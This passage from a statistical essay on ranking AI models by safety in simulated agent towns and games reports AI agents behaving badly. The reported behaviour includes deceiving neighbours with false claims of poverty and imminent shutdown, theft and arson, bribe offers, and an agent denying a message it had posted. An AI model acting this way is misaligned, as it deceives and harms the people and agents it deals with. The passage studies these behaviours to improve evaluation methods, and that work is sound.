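| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0 (0.0) | 6.3 (4.6) | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 4.4 (0.8) | 4.2 (4.0) | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 3.8 (1.2) | 2.7 (3.7) | 5.1 |

The counts varied less than a Poisson distribution would predict under heavy traffic, but much more under threat. A Poisson interval for Gemini's mean under threat would run from 7.1 to 10.9 copies, while the interval Zhang and colleagues calculated from the actual spread runs from 2.7 to 15.3. The spread in a calm scenario is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many runs a stressful one needs.

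A common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026) applies to repeated events in asthma patients. Each patient has their own underlying rate. For a simulated town, each run would have its own rate, so that some runs are peaceful and others violent. If m is the mean count and φ measures how much the rates differ, then

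variance = m + φm²

chance of a clean run = (1 + φm)^(−1/φ)

When φ is close to zero, this becomes the Poisson distribution, and one crime-free run limits the mean to about 3 crimes per run. The limit rises to 19 with φ = 1 and to 59 with φ = 1.5. Both values are realistic, since the counts under threat in the table imply φ between about 0.4 and 1.5. One crime-free run is therefore weak evidence even for a low average.

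Longer runs don't solve the problem. If the mean count per run is m, the squared relative standard error of the mean over n runs is (1/m + φ)/n. A longer run increases m, which shrinks the first term but leaves φ unchanged. If φ is 1, showing that one model averages 100 crimes and another 200 takes about 33 runs of each, and doubling the length of every run hardly changes the number of runs needed. If we assumed a Poisson distribution, which sets φ to 0, we would calculate that one run of each is more than enough.

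### Average or worst case

When counts are bursty, the order of two models can depend on how the evaluator summarises the runs. The following crime counts are invented, with ten runs of each model:

- Model A: 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 26, 27, 29, 30, 32
- Model B: 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 150

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 | 17.5 | B |
| Median | 25 | 2.5 | B |
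| Worst run | 32 | 150 | A |
| Runs with more than 20 crimes | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | B |
| Runs with more than 100 crimes | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | A |

The mean is the right summary if harm adds up, for example if an insurer pays for every theft. But one run could reverse this ranking. If Model B's worst run had reached 250 crimes, its mean would have been 27.5 and Model A would have looked safer. Rare disasters barely change the median, so it is a bad choice for a safety ranking.

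Reporting each model's worst run draws attention to disasters, but the result depends on luck and on the number of runs. If Model B has a 10% chance of a violent run, there is a 59% chance of seeing no violence in five runs and a 35% chance of seeing none in ten. A model with more runs also has more chances to produce a bad one, so worst runs are comparable only between models with the same number of runs.

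If the main concern is a disaster that can't be undone, the probability of exceeding a threshold is usually the best summary. It has a clear meaning and doesn't grow just because the evaluator makes more runs. But each run only shows whether the threshold was exceeded, so estimating the probability takes as many runs as it would for any other rare harm. In the example, one model exceeded the threshold in none of its ten runs and the other in one of ten, which is no evidence of a difference. The evaluator also has to choose the threshold before seeing the results, since a limit of 20 crimes favours Model B and a limit of 100 favours Model A. With only ten runs per model, an evaluator can publish all twenty crime counts so that readers can see the bursts.

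### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Recent work on single replies shows how much a small sample can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%. The Llama model looked safer than the Qwen model with few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

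Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a case. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

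The method would be hard to use for a simulated town. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators don't have for Claude or Gemini. The correction for a full run would also multiply the ratios for thousands of successive choices, so a few runs would probably dominate the estimate.

Reaching a rare event in stages is more promising. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, search for new prompts near them, and repeat. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of the final event. The method needs only prompts and answers, and can work with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates apply to an artificial collection of prompts, so the behaviour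 may be more or less common in real use.

In a simulated town, the stages could be 20 crimes, 100 crimes and total collapse. If 20% of runs reach the first stage, the evaluator saves those towns and restarts each one several times with fresh randomness. If 20% of the restarts reach the second stage, and 20% of restarts from there end in collapse, the estimated probability of collapse is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This could take far fewer runs than starting every run from the beginning and waiting for collapses, but restarts from the same saved town share a history, so they aren't fully independent.

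Safety evaluators already test some dangerous tasks in stages, starting the agent from a prepared state at each step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), examines what such tests prove when the agent never succeeds. It uses data from Phuong and colleagues (2024), in which a model failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the task stays below 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

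The same record therefore supports very different claims depending on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. In a town where memories and stolen credits persist, agents may keep much of their progress, so a clean record would cover fewer attempts. The calculation also assumes that the prepared states are at least as favourable to the agent as those it would reach by itself, which the tests don't check.

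All these methods estimate the probability of a harm that someone has already defined. The classic Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will show a new kind of harm. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. For example, if 40 runs each show at most one harm, and two kinds of harm have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 2/40, or 5%.

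Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into an upper limit in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Developers can check the limit after every test and stop when it is low enough, without the extra false claims that repeated checking normally causes. On records of real coding agents, the limit was tighter than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checks. The basic version assumes that test and deployment tasks come from the same distribution. An extension allows for a known difference between the distributions, but a town's designers rarely know how its situations compare with those that agents will meet elsewhere.

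## Does the order survive a change of measure, scenario or group of agents?

Running the same simulated town more times makes each model's average there more precise, but it cannot show whether the models would keep their order in a different town, under a different definition of harm, or among different agents.

### New scenarios or new runs

Suppose that several models each run R times in each of S scenarios. We can split the score of model m in run r of scenario s into five parts:

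y(m,s,r) = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m,s) + ε(m,s,r)

As before, μ is the overall average, α(m) is model m's difference from that average, and ε is random variation between runs. β(s) is the amount by which scenario s raises or lowers every model's score, so it cancels when we compare models run in the same scenarios. γ(m,s) is the model × scenario interaction, the additional amount by which scenario s raises or lowers model m's score, and it doesn't cancel.

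If the scenarios are independent draws from some larger set, averaging over S of them divides the variance of γ by S. Averaging over all S × R runs divides the variance of ε by S × R. The variance of a model's score, as an estimate of its tendency across the whole set, is therefore

σ²(model × scenario) / S + σ²(run) / (S × R).

More runs per scenario shrink only the second term, while more scenarios shrink both. For example, the run-to-run standard deviation in the invented towns is 95 crimes, a variance of roughly 9,000. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 60 crimes, a variance of 3,600.

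| Scenarios | Runs in each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3,600 + 1,800 | 73 crimes |
| 1 | 60 | 3,600 + 150 | 61 crimes |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,600 + 9 | 60 crimes |
| 3 | 20 | 1,200 + 150 | 37 crimes |
| 10 | 6 | 360 + 150 | 23 crimes |
| 60 | 1 | 60 + 150 | 14 crimes |

Increasing the number of runs in a single scenario from 60 to 1,000 lowers the standard error by one crime, whereas spreading the original 60 runs over three scenarios lowers it by 24 crimes.

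A new scenario usually costs something to build. If it costs as much as c runs, then S scenarios with R runs each cost S × (c + R). Multiplying this by the variance cancels S, and the product is smallest when

R = √[ c × σ²(run) / σ²(model × scenario) ].

With the variances above and a scenario that costs as much as ten runs, R is √(10 × 2.5), or 5. After five runs in each scenario, another scenario is a better use of the money than more runs. If a scenario costs nothing extra, one run in each is best.

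The interaction also sets a minimum number of scenarios that no number of runs can replace. With scenarios as the unit of analysis, the sample-size formula for detecting a gap of 100 crimes between two models, with 80% power, gives

S = 7.85 × 2 × (3,600 + 9,000 / R) / 100².

This comes to 20 scenarios with one run each, nine with five runs each, and six even with unlimited runs.

An evaluator can estimate the interaction from the gap between two models in each scenario. If both models have the same variances, the variance of these gaps across scenarios is 2σ²(model × scenario) + 2σ²(run) / R. Subtracting the part due to runs and halving the rest gives the interaction variance. The estimate requires at least two scenarios and preferably many more, since a variance from two or three values is very rough.

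All of this assumes that the scenarios are independent draws, but variants of one town aren't independent. If the interactions in any two scenarios have correlation ρ, the first term becomes σ²(model × scenario) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / S]. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error can't fall below 42 crimes, however many variants the evaluator writes.

### Different measures of the same town

Scoring the same runs on a different measure can change the order. The Claude town in Emergence World had no recorded crimes, but Akkil and colleagues verified 18 deceptions there, compared with 12 in the mixed town, five in the Gemini town, four in the Grok town and none in the GPT-5-mini town. The Claude town's deceptions were false claims of poverty, in which an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the ledger showed unspent credits.

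This second ranking is no firmer than the first. Each message is counted as a separate deception, so a false plea to five neighbours counts five times. The 29 messages that the judge flagged in the Claude town came from only about six episodes. Eleven belonged to experiments that the agents had declared in advance, in which they spread false claims to see how the others would react. Akkil and colleagues exclude these eleven, but say that doing so is a matter of definition.

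Even the claim that the Claude town had the most deceptions depends on how one treats doubtful cases. In the mixed town, nine flagged statements had no record to check them against. If all nine were lies, the mixed town would have 21 deceptions and the Claude town 18. The length of the runs matters too. The Grok town had four deceptions in about four days, or roughly one a day, compared with 1.2 a day in the Claude town.

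Measured corruption depends heavily on whether offers count or only completed deals. Agents in the Grok town offered about 25 vote trades and five bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could verify only two completed vote trades, one of which ended in a refund, and no completed bribes.

The comparison between Grok and Gemini on crime depends on whether crimes are counted in total or per day. Gemini's town had more than three times as many crimes as Grok's, but both towns averaged about 46 per day.

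| Basis of comparison | Grok town | Gemini town |
|---|---|---|
| Total crimes | 183 | 683 |
| Crimes per day | about 46 | about 46 |
| Crimes per agent per day alive | 4.6 to 9 or more | 4.6 |
| Share of actions that were violations | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Judge's flags of all kinds by 3 April | 414 | 195 |

The third row divides the number of crimes by agent-days, the total days lived by all agents. The Gemini town had 150 agent-days, since ten agents lived for 15 days. The Grok town had at most 40, if all ten agents lived to the end of the fourth day. If they died at an even pace, it had only about 20, and its crime rate per agent-day was about twice Gemini's. Calculating the rate more precisely would require the exact times of death. The Grok town's duration of four days is also approximate, since the judge's flags there span six calendar dates. If the town lasted five full days, it had 37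 crimes a day rather than 46.

The share of actions has a different weakness, since it falls when an agent chats more between punches, even if the agent throws just as many punches per day.

The last row compares the towns over the same dates, ending on the last date with flags for the Grok town. By then the judge had flagged more than twice as many violations in the Grok town as in the Gemini town. These flags include deceptions, failed attempts and mentions of earlier crimes, so they aren't crime counts. They do suggest that violations started faster in the Grok town than in the Gemini town, even though the two towns' daily averages are equal.

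Early extinction cuts a crime count short, which makes a violent society look safer than it was. A rate per living agent corrects for the lost time, but it accounts for deaths only as missing data. It can also mislead near the end of a collapse, when the last survivors have few neighbours left to rob. Evaluators can publish the survival record beside the crime rate and compare the towns over an early period when every agent was still alive.

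### Who else lives in the town

Emergence World's mixed town provides preliminary evidence on whether a model behaves the same when the agents around it change. The table gives the share of each model's actions that were violations.

| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |

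Grok's rate was about ten times lower in the mixed town, where it fell slightly below GPT-5-mini's. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the mostly peaceful agents around the Grok agents restrained them. They call this kind of influence normative drift and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it.

The figures come from one published run of each town, so they can't establish this. Grok's rate in the mixed town rests on ten violations, nine of them by one agent. Grok also played all ten roles in its own town but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town. Roles may matter a lot, since the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8%. Rotating the models through the roles in repeated runs would separate the two effects.

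The slight rise for Claude is even less certain. It comes from a single agent, Kade, who threatened the Gemini agent Flora once and stole from Flora twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. (The threat wouldn't count as a crime under the paper's definition.) Kade committed these three violations in 4,122 actions, while the agent with the same role in the all-Claude town committed none in 1,826. At Kade's rate, we would expect 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in four, even if actions were independent.

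A large difference between towns also doesn't require the agents to change their character. Suppose that every crime in an all-Grok town provokes another with probability q, while other models never retaliate. One unprovoked crime then leads to an average of

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

crimes among Grok agents, which is ten if q is 0.9. Among neighbours who don't hit back, it leads to one. The agents would have the same dispositions in both towns, and their crime rates would still differ tenfold. The value of 0.9 is invented, but the published log of the Grok town's first day does contain chains of retaliation.

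The order on honesty also changed with the group of agents. Of the five towns, the one with only Claude agents had the most verified deceptions. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues attribute ten of the 12 verified deceptions to agents running on Gemini and none to agents running on Claude. However, the mixed town had only two Claude agents and, again, was run only once.

### Which models sit at the table

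A much larger experiment, in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect of the other agents more clearly. Language models played a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a fixed probability. If all six put in 2 units every round, they reach the target exactly.

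The percentages in this study are the shares of games in which the group reached the target. They don't measure safety or good judgement. When the probability of catastrophe is below one half, a group that reaches the target keeps less on average than one that contributes nothing. The table shows the results when all six players ran on the same model. Each model played 110 games at probabilities from 0 to 1.

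| Model | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 |

Grok 4.20 tied for first at reaching the target but had the lowest payoff, because its players kept contributing after the pool was full. Qwen3-235B almost always missed the target because most of its players stopped contributing in the last round.

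Huynh and colleagues then mixed two models in each game. They tested all ten pairs at three levels of risk, varied how the six seats were divided between the two models, and ran ten games of each combination, for a total of 1,500 games.

Groups of six Gemini players reached the target every time, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The 95% interval for that success rate is about 22% to 54%, so luck can't explain the fall from 100%. The Gemini players paid exactly their share, so a single missing payment of 2 units left the pool at 118, short of the 120 needed. Claude and Grok groups contributed more than necessary, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen player.

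Grok's wastefulness became useful when it played with Qwen. One Grok player among five Qwen players was enough for the group to reach the target in most games, whereas groups that combined Qwen with Gemini or GPT-5.6 Luna rarely did. An evaluator who looked only at single-model groups would have seen Gemini and Grok tie on success and Gemini win clearly on payoff, but would not have learned which of them helps a group of Qwen players.

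Ranking players individually gives yet another order. Players in a group share the same pool and the same risk, so those who contribute less have a higher expected payoff than the others, unless catastrophe is certain when the group fails. A ranking by individual earnings would therefore favor models that contribute less than their partners.

The ranking even depended on the size of the population. Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied others who earned more. In a population of six, Qwen did best. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected in this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when a model was picked at random. In a population of 30, with the six players in each game drawn at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. The winners also changed when agents responded only weakly to payoffs,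 or when one of the models was left out.

So "the safer model" can describe a model or a combination of models. If replacing one model with another improves the outcome in nearly every group, it makes sense to treat safety as a property of the model. In this game, however, the benefit of a replacement depended strongly on which models held the other seats. A claim about such a model's safety needs to specify those other models or average over a stated range of groups. Each group then counts as a scenario in the variance formula, and playing thirty games with one set of partners does not reduce the uncertainty about other partners.

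The experiment covers five models, one game and mainly one form of prompt. Each model's players sat in neighbouring seats, so the experiment may not fully separate the effects of seat position from those of group composition.

### The same scenario in different words

Changes that seem too small to make a new scenario can also alter the order. Huynh and colleagues tested several versions of their instructions on groups made up of a single model, running 20 games for each average reported here. With the original wording, Qwen players contributed the least, an average of 18.4 units. After the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average rose to 34.7, the second highest of the five models. Another rewording reduced Grok's average from 35.1 to 20.6, just below Claude's.

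Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers should test such changes before drawing conclusions. They ran the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier 30 times per condition. Here too, rewriting the instructions from prose to a bullet list affected the models differently, lowering cooperation by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2 but by only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

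The bullet list changed the gap in cooperation between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek by about 75 points, enough to reverse almost any lead GPT-5.2 could have had. If the list had lowered every model's cooperation by 76 points, the order would have stayed the same, because a ranking depends on the differences between models.

The four models' shifts in the team's October follow-up, listed earlier, allow a rough estimate of the two variances. The shifts have a standard deviation of about 36 points. Each shift is the difference between two formats, so it contains two interactions. Subtracting a small amount for luck and halving the remaining variance gives a standard deviation of about 25 points for the interaction. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's shift, 62 to 88 points, implies that the run-to-run standard deviation is also about 25 points.

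With 30 runs in one format, the variance of a model's cooperation rate is then 625 + 625/30, which gives a standard error of 25 points. About 97% of the variance comes from the choice of format. Ten runs in each of three formats would reduce the standard error to 15 points, and rewriting a prompt takes almost no work. The estimate is based on only four models and two formats, and on a change that had an unusually large effect.

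Other changes mattered much less. Describing the same game in moral terms made GPT-5.2 more cooperative, while the layout of the record of past moves had only a small effect. In the researchers' simulated social network, whose agents had fixed opinions on AI regulation, making like-minded agents slightly more likely to be connected at the start raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%.

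Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are part of the question from changes that shouldn't matter. Societies differ in who is connected to whom, so a result that depends on those connections holds for some societies and not others. But whether a persona is written as prose or bullets corresponds to nothing in the society being studied. If the order of two models depends on that format, the ranking partly reflects an arbitrary choice in writing the prompt.

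It is hard to predict which design choices matter, and testing one version of a simulation may not show which ones do. In the first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten recent posts instead of five increased their tendency to interact with like-minded agents by 0.030, on a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. Changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In the follow-up, Ye and colleagues found the opposite pattern for the same model. Showing more posts had an effect of 0.001 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.021), while changing activity had a clear effect of 0.068. The two papers used different statistical tests, but that wouldn't explain why the estimated effect of more posts almost disappeared.

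Ye and colleagues acknowledge that testing every choice with every model is too expensive, and recommend starting with the choices most closely related to the claim. For a ranking by cooperation, researchers would vary the agents' instructions and the description of the game before varying the layout of the agents' memories.

### Do safety benchmarks agree on the order?

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares how four benchmarks rank 12 models. The rankings would roughly agree if safety were a single property that all the benchmarks measured well. The benchmarks cover three kinds of risk: carrying out harmful requests, obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, and breaking rules in pursuit of a goal.

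They measured agreement with Kendall's W. For k benchmarks and n models, let Tᵢ be the sum of model i's places on all the benchmarks and T̄ the average of these sums. Without ties,

W = 12 × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² / [k² × (n³ − n)].

W is 1 if all the benchmarks give the same order, because the sums are then as far apart as possible. It is 0 if the benchmarks disagree so much that every model has the same sum. Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94).

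This is less agreement than chance would usually produce, since four random orders have an average W of 1/4. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is (k × W − 1) / (k − 1), which here is about −0.2. A model's place on one of these benchmarks was therefore not useful for predicting its place on the others.

The benchmarks could still be weakly related, because with 12 models and four benchmarks, agreement is significant in this test only if the average correlation reaches about 0.26. Random errors in the scores also reduce agreement, especially among models with similar scores. And the benchmarks measure different failures. A model can refuse to help with fraud and still obey a hidden instruction in an email, so it could rank high on one benchmark and low on another, and both ranks could be accurate.

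A model's first place on a simulated town's crime count therefore gives little reason to expect it to come first on another kind of safety test. Li and colleagues also reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that the realism of the test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear.

### Predicting a model's place in a new scenario

The rank intervals discussed earlier give the places a model could hold in the scenarios tested. A rank prediction interval gives a range of places for it in a scenario that nobody has run yet. Neuhof and Benjamini build one from the model's ordinary rank intervals in N separate scenarios.

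The researcher sorts the N best possible places from lowest to highest, and does the same with the N worst possible places. If a is the error allowed for variation between scenarios, the prediction interval runs from the best place at position

(N + 1) × a / 2, rounded down,

to the worst place at position

(N + 1) × (1 − a / 2), rounded up.

Suppose eight models have run in seven towns, and one model's 95% rank intervals are 1–2, 1–3, 1–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–5 and 6–8. With *a* = 0.5, the positions are 2 and 6. The sorted best places are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, and the second is 1. The sorted worst places are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 8, and the sixth is 5. The prediction interval is therefore 1 to 5.

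The method guarantees only a 45% chance that the interval covers the model's rank in a new town, because the allowed errors of 5% for each rank interval and 50% for the variation between towns add up. Neuhof and Benjamini use the same settings in their worked examples. The true coverage is often higher.

A stronger guarantee requires many scenarios, because a must be at least 2 / (N + 1). With seven towns, the minimum is 0.25. The interval then runs from the lowest best place to the highest worst place, here 1 to 8, and its guaranteed coverage is 70%. If the error is split equally between the two sources, 90% coverage requires 39 scenarios and 95% requires 79.

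A prediction interval describes how much a model's rank really varies from one scenario to the next, so adding scenarios doesn't shrink it toward a single rank. Two models can have the same interval for different reasons. Neuhof and Benjamini found an example among 44 methods for predicting from tabular data, tested on 51 datasets. One method had wide rank intervals on most datasets, while another had a precise rank on some and an uncertain rank on others. In simulated towns, more runs per town would reduce the first kind of uncertainty, but a model that does well in one town and badly in the next would still have a wide interval.

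The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the old ones. Neuhof and Benjamini approximated this with MMLU, the knowledge test described earlier, by setting aside ten of its 57 subjects at random and predicting the models' ranks in them. Designers of simulated towns rarely choose their scenarios at random. If they write 39 towns that all have ten residents, a town hall and a command for punching, the interval may be reasonable for a fortieth town of that kind. The guarantee does not extend to a group of agents that runs a warehouse or answers customers' emails.

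The coverage is also an average over new scenarios, so it is not guaranteed for the particular scenario a user cares about. As with the marginal rank intervals, it holds only for a model chosen beforehand.

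## What must be shown before saying publicly that one model is safer?

Public claims about a simulation range in strength from "an agent once set fire to a house" to "Claude is the safest model". Stronger claims need more runs, and the strongest also need more scenarios. The table lists five claims and the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | One observation is | Runs and scenarios | Test or interval |
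|---|---|---|---|
| This happened once | an event in the log | one run | none, but someone has to check the log |
| A tends to do this here | a run | at least five runs of one scenario | confidence interval for A |
| A does better than B here | a run, or a seed that both models share | four runs each if the gap is three standard deviations, 64 if it is half of one | Welch's, Fisher's or a paired test |
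| A is the best of these models | a run | enough runs to separate A from every rival | a test against each rival, corrected for the number of models |
| A is safer | a scenario | many scenarios with a few runs in each | interval for the average gap across scenarios |

The AI Village shows what evidence the first claim needs. Its 27 agents, running on different companies' models, work on shared goals for eight hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it as a field site, not a controlled experiment. During one game, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having revealed it. The timestamped log contained the message, but other agents began to doubt it, and the one that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. An observer who relied on the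 agents' accounts could have got the event wrong. The log supports the sentence "In one game, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied a message that it had posted." It can't show how often the model does this, or whether other models do it less.

Saying that a model "tends to" do something requires repeated runs. If the model does it in all n runs, the lower 95% confidence limit on how often it does so is 0.05^(1/n), which is 47% for four runs and 55% for five. Saying that it "usually" does so, meaning more than half the time, therefore takes at least five runs, even if it does so in every one. A suitable wording is "Agents running on model A passed a law against theft in all five runs of this town." For a count, the sentence should give the average and its interval, such as "200 crimes per run over five runs (95% interval 83 to 317)".

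A comparison needs repeated runs of both models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a significance test that correctly described two observed runs but could not establish that the two methods differed, because the experiment had too few runs. With enough runs, a report can state the result directly. Yadav and colleagues ran an information-sharing game five times per model, and their data support the statement "Groups of o3-mini agents completed more tasks than groups of o3 agents in this game, 103 against 34 on average."

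To call a model the best, an evaluator has to show that it beats every rival. A model can be wrongly called the best only if it appears to beat a model that is at least as good. With M models, at most M could be wrongly called the best, so running each test at a significance level of 5% / M keeps the total risk of this error at or below 5%. For the eight models in Yadav and colleagues' game, the threshold is 0.6%. The p-value for Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over each rival, calculated from the published averages and intervals, is below 0.3%, so "Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most tasks of the eight models tested in this game" is justified. In the Business Arena marketplace, the p-value for Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 23%, so the results do not justify saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro made the most profit of the models tested.

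The claim that model A is safer also covers situations that nobody has simulated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. To support a claim about simulated towns beyond those tested, the scenarios must be drawn from a stated range. With the invented variances used earlier, detecting a gap of 100 crimes took nine scenarios with five runs each.

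The word "safer" also combines several harms. A reasonable rule is to call A safer than B only if A is better on at least one measure and no worse by more than the indifference margin on any other. If agents running on A commit fewer crimes but tell more lies, the evaluator should report both results without calling A safer. Even when the evidence is good, the public statement should name the measures and the range of settings tested, for example "Across 20 randomly chosen variants of this town, agents running on A committed fewer crimes than agents running on B and deceived each other no more often."

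### What existing standards ask for

Most official guidance on AI evaluation dates from 2026, is voluntary and was written for benchmarks. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, which covers setting objectives, running tests and reporting results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran every task five times in their own study of 14 models. They also ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and not to present a single run as proof of reliable capability.

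Nine countries and the European Union cooperate on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July, recommends that evaluators define in advance what they are measuring and balance statistical power against their budget. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. Ranking models by crimes in a simulated town involves all three, although the guidance notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

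Two government bodies offer more general advice. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the network's members agree that evaluators should set objectives beforehand, make their methods repeatable, estimate uncertainty and explicitly justify any claim about the real world. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators share at least the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

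ISED also recommends confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. In its example, two models answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, and their intervals overlap. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant, but here the difference isn't significant when tested directly. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so chance could easily produce a four-point gap.

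Bjarnason and colleagues, who measured the randomness of agents, recommend running each task several times and using a power analysis to decide how many runs are needed. Mustahsan and colleagues, who also measured it, say a single score is incomplete without a measure of variance.

Actual reporting falls far short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the reports left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

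Companies that use such results in advertising also face legal rules. The European Union's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising requires comparisons to be objective and to concern material, relevant, verifiable and representative features. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. If an advertisement says that tests prove a claim, the company must have tests that prove it. A developer that advertised its model as "the safest" after a single run of one simulated town would have trouble showing that the result was representative.

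### Flagging outliers instead of ranking

England's health service groups hospital trusts into three mortality bands instead of ranking them in a league table. It compares the number of deaths after admission to each trust with the number expected for its patients. According to *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), nine of 118 trusts had more deaths than expected in 2025, 101 were within the expected range and eight had fewer. The release describes a high result as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and warns that a normal or low result doesn't prove good care. The guidance page *Summary hospital level mortality indicator* calls it inappropriate to rank trusts by this measure.

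Statisticians display such comparisons on a funnel plot. Each hospital is a point, with its number of patients on the horizontal axis and its death rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the target rate p, and curved control limits show how far a hospital with n patients could stray from it by luck:

p ± z × √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

The limits narrow as n grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. HQIP, which commissions many clinical audits in England and Wales, defines an alert in *What are outliers?* as a result more than two standard deviations from expected performance, and an alarm as one more than three away.

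The same method could flag models whose simulated societies collapse unusually often. The table shows the limits for different numbers of runs if the target is a collapse in 30% of runs.

| Runs of the model | Alert if collapses are below | Alert if above | Alarm if above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 71% | 91% |
| 10 | 1% | 59% | 73% |
| 50 | 17% | 43% | 49% |
| 200 | 24% | 36% | 40% |

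Five runs can be enough to show that a model is unusually dangerous, but not that it is unusually safe, because even no harmful outcomes in five runs would be consistent with the target. The limits for five and ten runs are approximate because the formula assumes a bell curve.

A funnel plot does not rank models inside its limits, which avoids most of the false precision of a ranking. Its results still depend on technical choices. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, applied several methods to 41 heart surgery units. The main methods flagged three units in total but agreed on only one. A version that ignored overdispersion, the variation beyond simple chance, flagged several more. *The probability of being identified as an outlier* found that the choice of formula for the control limits also changes a hospital's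 chance of being flagged.

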